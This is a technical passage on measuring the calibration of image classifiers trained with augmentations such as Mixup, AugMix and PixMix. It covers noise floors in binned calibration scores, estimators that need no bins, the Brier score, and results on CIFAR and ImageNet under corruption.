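The corresponding floor for ECE is about a fifth lower. If the number of bins is fixed, a larger test set lowers the floor. If each bin holds 100 predictions, as in the AugMix paper, a larger test set adds bins but doesn't change the floor. In that case the floor for RMS error is at most 5%, because p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, so an RMS error well above 5% must include real miscalibration.

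Scores on clean images are often lower than that. In the AugMix paper, one network trained with AugMix had an RMS error of 2.2% on clean CIFAR-10 and misclassified 6.5% of the images. A perfectly calibrated network with the same error rate could have a noise floor as high as 2.5%. The exact floor depends on how the confidences are spread, but 2.2% is weak evidence of miscalibration.

Noise also makes methods look more alike. The square of the noise adds to the square of the true error, so with a noise floor of 4%, true errors of 1% and 3% would appear as about 4.1% and 5%. The second error would look only about a fifth larger than the first, when it is actually three times as large.

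The noise floor also varies with accuracy, which can reverse a comparison. Minderer and colleagues tested a family of ResNets on 40,000 ImageNet images after temperature scaling. ECE had a nearly linear relationship with classification error, but its direction depended on the number of bins. The more accurate networks had higher ECE with few bins but lower ECE with 5,000 bins of eight predictions each. The reversal occurs because noise adds less to the ECE of an accurate network. If an augmentation raises accuracy on corrupted images, part of its apparent calibration gain may likewise come from a lower noise floor when each bin holds few predictions.

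Testers can estimate the floor for their own network by simulation. They keep the network's confidences, mark each prediction as correct at random with a probability equal to its confidence, and compute the score with the same bins. Repeating this a few hundred times shows the range of scores a perfectly calibrated network with those confidences would get. If the network's actual score falls within that range, it is not evidence of miscalibration.

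### The bin size in the PixMix paper

In the PixMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues report computing RMS error with adaptive binning, but they do not give the number of predictions per bin. The best clue is a calibration function in PyTorch-OOD, a library for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The library's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* credits the function to code that Hendrycks's group published with ImageNet-A. The default is 100 predictions per bin, the same as in the AugMix paper. PixMix probably used 100 too, but this is not confirmed.

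If it did, noise alone could produce an RMS error of up to 4.2% in networks with error rates of about 22.5%. PixMix, AutoAugment and Cutout have about that error rate and the lowest clean ImageNet scores in the PixMix paper. Their RMS errors are 3.6% for PixMix and AutoAugment and 3.8% for Cutout, so these scores do not show which of the three is best calibrated on clean images. Hendrycks and colleagues have published the weights of their PixMix networks, so a tester can recompute those networks' scores with known bins.

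The loop in PyTorch-OOD's calibration error function leaves out the last bin, which holds the most confident predictions. On 10,000 images this drops only 100 predictions, but with 100 to 199 images there is only one bin, so the function returns a calibration error of zero whatever the network predicts. With fewer than 100 images there are no bins, and the function crashes. The code needs correcting before it is used to score single classes or small samples.

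### Estimators without bins

More data alone does not make a binned estimate accurate. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) notes that the binned estimate of the squared error approaches the true value only if the bins adapt to the data. Two methods from 2026 avoid bins.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, estimate the quantity behind ECE by cross-validation. For a network's confidence in its predicted class, the method works like this:

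1. Divide the test predictions into several parts and set one part aside.
2. On the other parts, fit a function that predicts accuracy from confidence. Berta and colleagues start from temperature scaling and refine it with many small decision trees.
3. Use that function to judge whether each prediction in the part set aside is overconfident or underconfident.
4. Let c be a prediction's confidence, and let a be 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Score the prediction as c − a if the function judged it overconfident and as a − c if it judged it underconfident.
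5. Repeat this for every part and average the scores.

A wrong judgment in step 3 can only lower the expected result, so on average the estimate does not exceed the true error. In the worked example, correct judgments at all three levels give 8.5%. If the function misclassifies the 200 underconfident predictions as overconfident, the estimate falls to 4.5%. Berta and colleagues tested the method on tasks built from real classifiers with known true error, and it was among the most accurate of 17 estimators for two-class problems. It can also report overconfidence and underconfidence separately, which would be useful for Mixup. Berta and colleagues also prove that no unbiased estimator exists, even in a very simple setting.

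Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, sort the predictions by confidence and compare neighbours. With a_i and c_i for the i-th prediction in that order, their measure is

rankECE = (1/n)·Σ_i (a_i − c_i)(a_(i+1) − c_(i+1)), for i from 1 to n − 1.

Neighbours have nearly the same confidence. If the network is overconfident at that level, both differences tend to be negative and their product is positive on average. If it is calibrated, the differences are independent and each averages zero, so the products also average zero and the estimate has no noise floor. The result estimates the square of the RMS error, which is 0.00775 in the worked example. Chatterjee and Barber prove that its expected value never exceeds the true squared error. The expected value falls short by at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total amount by which the gap between accuracy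 and confidence rises and falls as confidence goes from 0 to 1.

For 10,000 predictions from a calibrated network with confidence near 0.9, rankECE varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.0009, the square of a 3% error. It therefore cannot reliably distinguish a true error of 3% from zero on one test set the size of CIFAR-10's. Chatterjee and Barber tested rankECE on synthetic data and on predictions of whether Amazon and Yelp reviews were positive, but not on image classifiers.

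Chatterjee and Barber restate a proof that, without assumptions about how accuracy varies with confidence, the worst-case error of any estimate of calibration error stays large however many images are available. They consider it a mild assumption that accuracy varies fairly smoothly with confidence for standard classifiers.

### Accuracy and the Brier score

A classifier can have a good calibration score without being useful. The AugMix paper notes that even random guessing is roughly calibrated if all classes get nearly equal probabilities.

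Reporting each method's mean confidence and accuracy also helps show where a calibration gain comes from. Suppose that in fog the baseline has a mean confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 60%, a signed gap of +20 points. One augmentation could cut that gap to +10 points by lowering mean confidence to 70%, and another could do so by raising accuracy to 70%, but only the second would classify more images correctly.

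The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to separate likely successes from likely failures. This is easiest to see in a simpler version that uses only the predicted class and averages (c − a)². Hendrycks and colleagues give its decomposition in the AugMix paper:

Brier score = (RMS calibration error)² + refinement,

where refinement is the average of acc(1 − acc) over the levels of confidence. In the worked example, refinement is

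0.5 × 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.65 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.182,

and adding 0.00775 gives a Brier score of about 0.190. Compare a classifier with the same overall accuracy, 72%, that gives every prediction a confidence of 0.72. Its calibration is perfect, but its Brier score is 0.72 × 0.28, or about 0.202, which is worse. Its confidence is no help in deciding which predictions a person should check.

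Roschewitz and colleagues list further advantages of the full Brier score. It covers the probabilities of all classes, and it is proper, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities.

The Brier score cannot replace a calibration score, however. In the worked example, miscalibration makes up only 4% of the total, so a modest gain in accuracy could outweigh a large loss of calibration. Minderer and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a straight line that predicts Brier score from classification error across all their networks, then looking at how far each network lay above or below it.

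Accuracy can also matter more than calibration in practice. Minderer and colleagues considered a system that declines to answer when its confidence is low, with a penalty for declining and a larger one for a mistake. They compared two ResNets, the larger of which had an error rate 8 points lower but an ECE 0.9 points higher. The larger network had the lower overall penalty at every penalty ratio they tried, as long as the system declined no more than 70% of images. The result might differ for a calibration gap of 10 or 20 points, which is common under heavy corruption.

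### Choices to fix before a test

Each of these choices can change how the methods rank, so a tester who makes them after seeing the results can pick the version that favours one method.

For binning, it is enough to use the same number and type of bins for every method and to publish the noise floor beside the scores. Reporting both ECE and RMS calibration error takes no extra work, since both come from the same bins.

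The standard corruption sets contain 75 versions of every test image, so a tester can either compute the calibration error for each version and average the 75 results, or pool all the predictions and compute one error. Pooling lets opposite errors cancel. If predictions with confidence 0.7 are right 60% of the time in fog and 80% of the time under JPEG compression, the pooled error is zero, while the average of the two separate errors is 10 points. Pooling would favour a network that is overconfident on some corruptions and underconfident on others. The AugMix paper specifies how to average classification error over corruptions and severities, but not how to average calibration error.

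Even an average of separate scores can mislead, because it combines mild and severe corruption. In Ovadia and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, temperature scaling had a lower ECE than an ensemble at the lower quartile but a higher ECE at the median. Reporting results separately for each severity shows where the ranking changes.

On ImageNet-R, the ranking of methods can also depend on whether confidence is computed over all 1,000 outputs or only the 200 relevant ones. Minderer and colleagues used the 200. Suppose two networks each give their top class a probability of 0.5 and are right 60% of the time, so both are underconfident by 10 points. One gives the 800 irrelevant classes a total probability of 0.3, and the other gives them 0.05. Dropping those classes raises the first network's confidence to 0.71 and the second's to 0.53. If their accuracy stays at 60%, the first is now overconfident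 by 11 points and the second underconfident by 7. Published calibration scores for Mixup and CutMix on ImageNet-R conflict, so it is worth checking which outputs each paper used.

Temperature scaling can also reverse a ranking. A network that is underconfident by 10 points everywhere has a higher ECE than one that is overconfident by 6 points on half its predictions and underconfident by 6 on the rest. But a single temperature moves all confidences in the same direction, so it can remove most of the first network's error and little of the second's. Reports should therefore give scores before and after scaling. The PixMix paper does not mention temperature scaling, so its scores are presumably for unscaled networks.

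The images used to fit the temperature also matter. If one method's temperature is fitted on clean images and another's on corrupted ones, the second has an advantage unrelated to its training. Minderer and colleagues fitted the temperature on a random fifth of the ImageNet validation images and tested on the rest. For ImageNet-C, they also excluded corrupted copies of the fitting images from the test set.

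The last choice is how many times to train each network. Each run starts from random weights and uses the images in a random order, so two runs of the same method give different scores. If two methods score 8.2% and 8.8%, and repeated runs of each vary by half a point, a second run could easily reverse their order. The AugMix paper gives one calibration score per method and architecture, with no spread over runs, though it tests four architectures on CIFAR-10. The 75 corrupted versions do not replace repeated training, because they all test the same trained network on the same underlying pictures. The mean and standard deviation over several runs of each method show whether a difference is larger than the variation between runs.

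## Testing on CIFAR: clean images, then corrupted ones

In the AugMix paper (2019), Hendrycks and colleagues trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10, using standard augmentation, Mixup, CutMix or AugMix. They measured RMS calibration error on the clean test images and on CIFAR-10-C. Each cell below gives the error on clean images and then on corrupted ones, in percent.

| Training | All-convolutional | DenseNet | Wide ResNet | ResNeXt | Mean |
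|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4, 21.2 | 7.5, 26.7 | 6.8, 27.6 | 3.0, 16.4 | 5.7, 23.0 |
| Mixup | 12.6, 9.7 | 15.6, 12.9 | 14.0, 11.1 | 13.5, 11.7 | 13.9, 11.4 |
| CutMix | 3.1, 15.4 | 5.4, 25.6 | 5.0, 17.8 | 3.5, 19.6 | 4.2, 19.6 |
| AugMix | 2.2, 5.2 | 5.0, 11.7 | 4.2, 8.7 | 3.0, 8.3 | 3.6, 8.5 |

In every network, Mixup had the highest calibration error of the four methods on clean images and the second lowest on corrupted ones. Corruption lowered it for all four Mixup networks and raised it for the other twelve networks.

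The four methods misclassified nearly the same share of clean images, between 5.0% and 5.4% on average, so accuracy does not explain Mixup's poor calibration score on those images. Error rates on corrupted images differed much more: 29.0% for standard training, 23.5% for Mixup, 30.3% for CutMix and 12.5% for AugMix. AugMix's accuracy was 16.5 points higher than standard training's, which would shrink an overconfident network's signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) by 16.5 points at the same average confidence. AugMix's lower calibration error may therefore come mostly from better recognition of corrupted images.

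CutMix's gain is less certain. It lowered the mean calibration error on corrupted images by 3.4 points without improving accuracy, but with the ResNeXt it raised the calibration error from 16.4% to 19.6%.

### Why Mixup's ranking reverses

RMS error has no sign, so a modest change from 13.9% to 11.4% could accompany a switch from underconfidence to overconfidence. The change probably occurs because Mixup's soft labels make the network underconfident on clean images. Corruption then lowers accuracy faster than confidence, which raises the signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) from a negative value towards zero. Strong enough corruption pushes the gap above zero, making the network overconfident. A baseline network is already slightly overconfident on clean images, so corruption only widens its gap.

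The following figures are invented to illustrate this.

| Images | Baseline accuracy | Baseline confidence | Baseline gap | Mixup accuracy | Mixup confidence | Mixup gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95% | 98% | +3 | 96% | 84% | −12 |
| Severity 1 | 88% | 94% | +6 | 90% | 80% | −10 |
| Severity 3 | 75% | 88% | +13 | 79% | 74% | −5 |
| Severity 5 | 52% | 80% | +28 | 58% | 66% | +8 |

Mixup's absolute gap is larger than the baseline's on clean images and at severity 1, but smaller at severities 3 and 5. By linear interpolation, the absolute gaps are equal near severity 1.7, where both networks are off by about 8 points in opposite directions, and Mixup's signed gap reaches zero near severity 3.8. Averaged over the three severities, the absolute gap is 15.7 points for the baseline and 7.7 for Mixup.

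Suppose the baseline is overconfident and Mixup lowers the signed gap by d points. Mixup then has the smaller absolute gap if the baseline is overconfident by more than d/2 points. At severity 1 in the example, d is 16 and the baseline is overconfident by only 6 points, so Mixup does worse. At severity 3, d is 18 and the baseline is overconfident by 13 points, so Mixup does better.

### How well the evidence fits

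Although ECE is unsigned, it is enough to prove that some Mixup networks are underconfident on clean images. Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 using Mixup with α = 1. It classified 95.6% of clean images correctly and had an ECE of 14.0%. Because confidence cannot exceed 100%, overconfidence can contribute no more to the ECE than the error rate, which is 4.4 points. Underconfidence must therefore contribute at least 9.6 points.

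Their results also repeat the reversal found in 2019. The baseline's ECE was 3.3% on clean images and 17.6% on CIFAR-10-C, while Mixup's was 14.0% and 12.4%. On corrupted images, however, the Mixup network's accuracy was 79.3%, so its average confidence could exceed its accuracy by up to 20.7 points. Its ECE of 12.4% could therefore reflect underconfidence, overconfidence or both.

In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-100, sorted the clean test predictions into 15 bins and plotted accuracy minus confidence in each to show whether the models were over- or underconfident. Only the models trained with Mixup were underconfident. Ensembles of Mixup networks were more underconfident than single ones, since averaging the members' probabilities lowers confidence further wherever they disagree. Strong label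 smoothing also harmed the calibration of ensembles, which suggests that the soft labels are the cause.

Wen and colleagues state that models tend towards overconfidence as corruption severity increases, and they use this to explain why Mixup ensembles keep a low ECE on corrupted images. They do not plot the signed gap by severity, so their evidence is weaker for corrupted images than for clean ones.

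The gap between confidence and accuracy does not always rise to zero under corruption. *Posterior Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Networks using Data Augmentation* (2024) compares ensembles on CIFAR-10-C at each severity. Ordinary ensembles tended to be overconfident and Mixup ensembles underconfident. The Mixup ensembles used α = 2, where the larger label share averages 0.69, compared with 0.75 at α = 1. Softer labels and ensemble averaging both make the gap on clean images more negative, so accuracy has to fall further before confidence exceeds it.

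Hu and colleagues report results for NoisyMix, a relative of Mixup that also blends a network's internal features and adds noise. Its accuracy fell only from 95.6% on clean images to 91.5% on CIFAR-10-C, and its ECE barely changed, from 20.2% to 20.8%. Overconfidence can account for at most 8.5 points of the ECE on corrupted images, because that was the error rate, so the network was still largely underconfident. This fits the explanation, because accuracy fell too little to close the gap between confidence and accuracy.

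Severity is an imperfect scale for finding where the signed gap changes sign. Hu and colleagues found that accuracy at the same severity can differ by more than 40 points between corruptions, and that severity 1 barely affects many networks. Plotting the gap against accuracy for each of the 75 corrupted sets would show the crossing point more clearly than averaging by severity.

### Correcting Mixup class by class

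If Mixup did well on corrupted images only because it started out underconfident, removing the underconfidence should remove the advantage. A correction that Wen and colleagues proposed, CAMixup (confidence-adjusted Mixup), comes close to testing this. It switches Mixup on and off for each class during training:

1. Set aside 2,500 of the 50,000 training images for validation.
2. After each pass through the training data, compute the network's accuracy and mean confidence on the validation images of each class.
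3. If accuracy is higher than confidence, train on that class without Mixup during the next pass. Otherwise, use Mixup.

On CIFAR-10, CAMixup used Mixup for cats and dogs in more than 80% of the passes, but for cars and ships in fewer than 10%. The network therefore got soft labels mainly for classes that were hard for it to classify.

Wen and colleagues tested CAMixup on BatchEnsemble, an ensemble whose members share most of their weights. These are averages over five runs with four members each:

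| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | Corrupted accuracy | Corrupted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 96.2% | 1.8% | 77.5% | 12.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixup | 97.0% | 6.4% | 80.0% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CAMixup | 96.9% | 1.2% | 81.1% | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 81.9% | 2.8% | 54.1% | 19.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mixup | 83.1% | 9.7% | 59.3% | 8.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | CAMixup | 83.0% | 2.3% | 59.7% | 8.9% |

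CAMixup removed most of Mixup's calibration error on clean images and kept nearly all of its calibration gain on corrupted ones. Underconfidence on clean images therefore cannot fully explain Mixup's advantage under corruption. Higher accuracy explains part of it. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, CAMixup's accuracy was 3.6 points higher than that of standard training, and its ECE was 3.2 points lower. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 5.6 points higher and ECE was 10.2 points lower. Because ECE fell by more than accuracy rose, CAMixup probably also lowered confidence on corrupted images, even though the two ensembles were about equally well calibrated on clean ones.

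CAMixup worked less well on clean images with ensembles of four separately trained networks, which were more underconfident to begin with. On CIFAR-100, it cut the Mixup ensemble's clean ECE from 9.4% to 5.2%, still well above the 2.1% of an ordinary ensemble. On CIFAR-100-C, ECE was 13.8% for the ordinary ensemble, 8.9% with Mixup, 8.6% with CAMixup and 6.7% with AugMix.

The method also depends on small validation samples. On CIFAR-100, 2,500 images is about 25 per class. If the network's true accuracy on a class is 80%, the measured accuracy will vary by about 8 points either way, so whether CAMixup uses Mixup on that class will sometimes depend on chance. Wen and colleagues also note that CAMixup treats all images in a class the same, however easy or hard they are.

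Qin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?*, used the signed gap to adjust label-preserving methods. They argue that a hard label is too certain for a heavily distorted image. Their method, AutoLabel, distorts validation images the same way as the training images and checks the network's calibration on them after each pass. If the network is overconfident at a given strength of distortion, AutoLabel lowers the true class's share of the label for training images distorted that much, and it raises the share if the network is underconfident.

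A Wide ResNet was trained on CIFAR-100 images that were rotated, sheared or recoloured by increasing amounts. With hard labels, strong distortions reduced clean accuracy. AutoLabel avoided much of this loss and gave a lower ECE than hard labels on both clean and corrupted images, with a larger advantage at stronger distortions. Keeping the original hard label is therefore not always best for calibration, even when the image contains no second object.

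### PixMix and CIFAR-100

The PixMix paper adds PixMix and a second dataset to the comparison. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a 40-layer Wide ResNet for 100 epochs with each method. They tested each network on clean images, the standard corruptions and C-bar, the corruptions chosen to look unlike the standard ones. The table gives RMS calibration errors in percent.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-100-C-bar |
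|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.4 | 22.7 | 22.4 | 14.6 | 31.2 | 30.9 |
| Mixup | 12.5 | 12.1 | 10.9 | 10.5 | 13.0 | 12.9 |
| CutMix | 5.0 | 18.6 | 17.8 | 12.2 | 29.3 | 26.5 |
| AugMix | 5.1 | 9.4 | 12.6 | 12.5 | 18.8 | 22.5 |
| PixMix | 2.6 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 8.1 | 8.9 |

PixMix had the lowest calibration error in every column. Its 3.7% on CIFAR-10-C is close to what chance alone could produce. If each bin held 100 predictions, a perfectly calibrated network with PixMix's 9.5% classification error could score up to about 2.9%.

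The AugMix networks here were trained without the Jensen-Shannon term, so full AugMix might do better. In the AugMix paper, a narrower Wide ResNet trained with the term had an RMS error of 8.7% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 9.4% here, but the lower error could be due to the different network rather than the term.

On CIFAR-100-C, Mixup had a lower calibration error than AugMix (13.0% against 18.8%) but misclassified more images (48.0% against 35.4%). Mixup cut the baseline's calibration error by 18 points but raised accuracy by only 2, so most of its calibration gain must come from lower confidence. AugMix cut calibration error by 12.4 points and raised accuracy by 14.6. A user who needs correct answers would prefer AugMix here.

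The results on clean images also fit the rule about half the distance between the gaps. Mixup nearly doubled calibration error on CIFAR-10, where the baseline's error was only 6.4%. On CIFAR-100 the baseline was more overconfident, with an error of 14.6%, and Mixup lowered this to 10.5%.

On C-bar, AugMix's calibration error was 3 to 4 points higher than on the standard corruptions, while Mixup's was the same or lower. AugMix's training images may therefore prepare a network better for the standard corruptions than for others. PixMix's error rose by only 1 or 2 points, but this may be partly because C-bar includes overlaid patterns similar to those PixMix trains on.

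### Why results on clean images disagree

Thulasidasan and colleagues concluded in 2019 that Mixup improves calibration on clean images, but the AugMix paper reported the same year that it worsens calibration on clean CIFAR-10 images. Later results also conflict. *Co-Mixup* (2021) reports a clean CIFAR-100 ECE of 3.9% for ordinary training, 17.7% for Mixup and 5.6% for CutMix, whereas the PixMix paper reports that Mixup lowered calibration error on the same dataset.

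**Mixing strength.** The choice of α can change the verdict by itself. Hu and colleagues varied it for their 18-layer ResNet and measured ECE in percent:

| α | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Mixup | 3.3 | 17.6 | 10.1 | 27.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 10.1 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.4 | 11.4 | 10.9 | 12.6 | 10.9 |
| 0.6 | 11.3 | 10.4 | 12.8 | 10.2 |
| 1.0 | 14.7 | 12.6 | 15.0 | 11.7 |

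At α = 0.2, Mixup was better calibrated than the baseline on both clean and corrupted images, so better calibration under corruption does not require poor calibration on clean images. However, Mixup was less accurate on corrupted images at α = 0.2 than at α = 1, with 77.0% compared with 79.2% on CIFAR-10-C.

These figures come from one random seed, so the jump in clean ECE between α = 0.2 and 0.4 needs confirmation. Thulasidasan and colleagues found that ECE was lowest for α between 0.2 and 0.4, but Hu and colleagues' Mixup networks were already worse calibrated than the baseline on clean images at 0.4. Both groups trained for 200 epochs with the same weight decay, but they lowered the learning rate on different schedules, and Thulasidasan and colleagues generally reported the epoch with the best validation accuracy. Neither difference has been shown to explain the conflicting results.

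*Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025) also reports that, with a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, large values of α tend to make predictions underconfident and can raise ECE. This general trend is better supported than any exact threshold for α.

In both the AugMix and PixMix papers, the Mixup networks had a weight decay of 0.0001 and the others 0.0005, so the comparison changes both the training method and the weight decay. In ordinary training, weaker weight decay tends to go with higher confidence. If that also holds for Mixup, the lower setting made these networks less underconfident, and Mixup's calibration on clean images would have been even worse at 0.0005. On corrupted images, the lower setting could have improved or worsened calibration, depending on whether the networks were underconfident or overconfident.

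Hu and colleagues also trained a smaller network, a Wide ResNet, on CIFAR-10. On clean images, its baseline ECE was 3.2%, close to the 18-layer ResNet's 3.3%, but with Mixup at α = 1 its ECE was 21.0%, compared with 14.0% for the 18-layer ResNet. Zhang, Deng and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why Mixup might suit large networks better.

In their simplest model, an input x is a list of p numbers, and its class y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input equals y·θ plus random noise of variance σ² in each number, where θ is a fixed pattern. The classifier estimates θ by averaging y_i·x_i over n training examples. From this estimate, θ̂, it computes the log-odds of class +1, which are the logarithm of that class's probability divided by the other's:

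log-odds = 2(θ̂·x)/σ².

The average θ̂ contains leftover noise, which makes its squared length about |θ|² + σ²p/n instead of |θ|². The extra length makes the log-odds too extreme. The definitions imply that the correct log-odds are the stated ones multiplied by about

c = |θ|²/(|θ|² + σ²p/n).

When there are many more examples than parameters, p/n is close to 0 and c is close to 1, so the classifier is nearly calibrated. As p/n grows, c falls and the classifier becomes more overconfident.

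Applying Mixup to the examples shrinks θ̂, and with it the log-odds, by a factor of about

m = (α + 1)/(2α + 1).

The value of m is 0.86 at α = 0.2 and 0.67 at α = 1, and calibration is best when m matches c. If |θ| and σ are both 1 and there are half as many parameters as examples, c is also 0.67. A prediction with confidence 0.90 is then right about 81% of the time, and Mixup at α = 1 lowers the confidence to 0.81, which matches that accuracy. With only one parameter per hundred examples, the same prediction is right almost 90% of the time, so Mixup at α = 1 makes it underconfident by about 9 points.

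Zhang, Deng and colleagues prove that some choice of mixing distribution lowers the true ECE when p/n lies in a suitable range, but that any fixed choice raises it when p/n is close enough to zero. If the pattern is strong enough, the benefit of a small amount of mixing grows with p/n. They also prove that Mixup still helps on shifted test data if the shift does not strengthen the pattern too much. A corruption that weakens the pattern meets this condition, and it makes the classifier more overconfident, so Mixup has more to correct.

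They then trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with α = 1, varying the width from 10 to 3,000 units and the depth from 1 to 24 hidden layers. Mixup lowered ECE in the larger networks and sometimes raised it in the smaller ones, as the theory predicts.

However, the number of weights alone does not predict how Mixup affects calibration in commonly used ResNets. These networks have far more weights than CIFAR has training images (50,000), yet Mixup at α = 1 made several of them worse calibrated on clean images. In the simple model, the ratio of parameters to examples determines how overconfident the classifier is before mixing, but in a real network this also depends on the architecture, the weight decay and the difficulty of the dataset. The baseline's signed gap on held-out images is therefore a more direct guide than the number of weights to how much mixing a network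 needs.

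## Testing on ImageNet as corruption grows more severe

On CIFAR-10, Mixup worsened calibration on clean images and improved it on corrupted ones. On ImageNet, it still improved calibration on corrupted images but barely worsened it on clean ones. For the ImageNet tests in the PixMix paper (2021), Hendrycks and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it for 90 more epochs with each augmentation. The table gives RMS calibration errors in percent and improvements over the baseline in percentage points.

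| Training | Clean | Gain | ImageNet-C | Gain | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5.6 | | 12.0 | | 20.7 | |
| Mixup | 5.8 | −0.2 | 7.3 | 4.7 | 13.2 | 7.5 |
| CutMix | 6.2 | −0.6 | 9.1 | 2.9 | 15.3 | 5.4 |
| AugMix | 4.5 | 1.1 | 9.2 | 2.8 | 15.0 | 5.7 |
| PixMix | 3.6 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 14.9 |
| Cutout | 3.8 | 1.8 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 17.1 | 3.6 |
| AutoAugment | 3.6 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 14.3 | 6.4 |
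| Stylized ImageNet | 4.2 | 1.4 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 14.0 | 6.7 |

The last method adds training images that a program has repainted in other styles.

The gain on clean images does not predict the gain under corruption. Mixup and CutMix gained nothing on clean images but gained 4.7 and 2.9 points on ImageNet-C. Cutout gained 1.8 points on clean images but only 0.9 on ImageNet-C, so a tester who had only clean images would have preferred it to Mixup. PixMix and AutoAugment tied on clean images, but PixMix gained more than twice as much on ImageNet-C-bar. Across the seven augmentations, the correlation between gains on clean images and on ImageNet-C is only 0.07. The true correlation could be higher, because seven methods are a small sample and most of the clean scores lie close to the noise floor.

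In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, Wen and colleagues also found that Mixup barely changed calibration on clean ImageNet images. They trained a ResNet-50 version of BatchEnsemble with four members. Its ECE was 2.0% with standard training, 2.1% with Mixup and 1.5% with CAMixup, which switches Mixup on and off by class. On CIFAR-100, Mixup more than tripled the ECE of the same kind of ensemble. Weaker mixing may explain part of the difference, since α is often 0.2 on ImageNet and 1 on CIFAR. Wen and colleagues did not test calibration on corrupted ImageNet images.

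### Better recognition or lower confidence

An overconfident network becomes better calibrated if its accuracy rises or its confidence falls. The PixMix paper does not report mean confidence, but its ImageNet-C-bar figures give an upper limit. Mean confidence can exceed accuracy by at most the RMS error, so the highest possible mean confidence is accuracy plus RMS error.

| Training | Accuracy on ImageNet-C-bar | RMS error | Highest possible mean confidence |
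|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 39.0% | 20.7% | 59.7% |
| Mixup | 45.0% | 13.2% | 58.2% |
| CutMix | 40.2% | 15.3% | 55.5% |
| AugMix | 43.5% | 15.0% | 58.5% |
| PixMix | 55.7% | 5.8% | 61.5% |

If the networks were overconfident by a similar amount on most predictions, their mean confidence was close to these limits. In that case, PixMix was about as confident as the baseline but correct much more often. Its accuracy was 16.7 points higher, more than its calibration gain of 14.9 points, so higher accuracy could account for the whole gain.

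CutMix raised accuracy by only 1.2 points but lowered calibration error by 5.4 points, so most of its calibration gain probably came from lower confidence. It hardly changed classification error on ImageNet-C either (77.8% of AlexNet's error, against 78.2% for the baseline), so under corruption its probabilities would be better calibrated but it would make about as many mistakes. AugMix made fewer mistakes than Mixup on ImageNet-C (71.0% of AlexNet's error, against 72.7%), but its calibration error was higher, as it was on CIFAR-100-C.

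Nearly three quarters of PixMix's accuracy gain on ImageNet-C-bar comes from four of the ten corruptions, all of them overlaid patterns like those PixMix trains on. If calibration followed accuracy, most of the 14.9-point calibration gain also came from these four, and a user whose images have other kinds of corruption can expect a smaller gain.

The baseline's calibration error was 20.7% on ImageNet-C-bar, against 12.0% on ImageNet-C. An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies about three fifths of the images in both sets, so more mistakes cannot explain the difference. The network was probably more confident in its mistakes on ImageNet-C-bar. An overlaid pattern adds structure that the network may mistake for an object, whereas blur and noise remove detail.

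### Calibration error at each severity

The ImageNet-C scores above are averages over five severities, so they do not show whether calibration error climbs steadily or jumps at the highest severity. The AugMix and PixMix papers both plot calibration error by severity but do not list the values.

In the AugMix paper (2019), Hendrycks and colleagues plotted RMS calibration error and Brier score for a ResNet-50 from clean images to severity 5. The RMS calibration error of AugMix and of ensembles stayed almost level, even though both made more mistakes as severity rose. In a similar plot for ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar in the PixMix paper, PixMix's calibration error rises much more slowly than the baseline's.

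A level curve can mean two very different things. As corruption increases,

change in signed gap = fall in accuracy − fall in mean confidence.

The gap stays the same whenever accuracy and confidence fall by equal amounts, whether those amounts are small or large. These invented networks illustrate the difference:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Clean confidence | Severity 5 accuracy | Severity 5 confidence | Gap, clean to severity 5 |
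|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 79% | 70% | 73% | +3 to +3 |
| B | 76% | 79% | 30% | 33% | +3 to +3 |
| C | 76% | 79% | 30% | 55% | +3 to +25 |

Networks A and B have the same flat curve, but A still recognises most corrupted images and B does not. B's falling confidence is useful because the user can see that something is wrong, and a system can pass doubtful images to a person. With C, the user would get much less warning. But a system using B would have to pass most images to a person, while one using A could keep working.

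Networks A and B can have the same Brier score. If each network assigns a single confidence to all its severity 5 predictions, both score 0.03² + 0.7 × 0.3, or about 0.211, on the AugMix paper's version of the Brier score. A calibration curve therefore needs a curve of classification error beside it.

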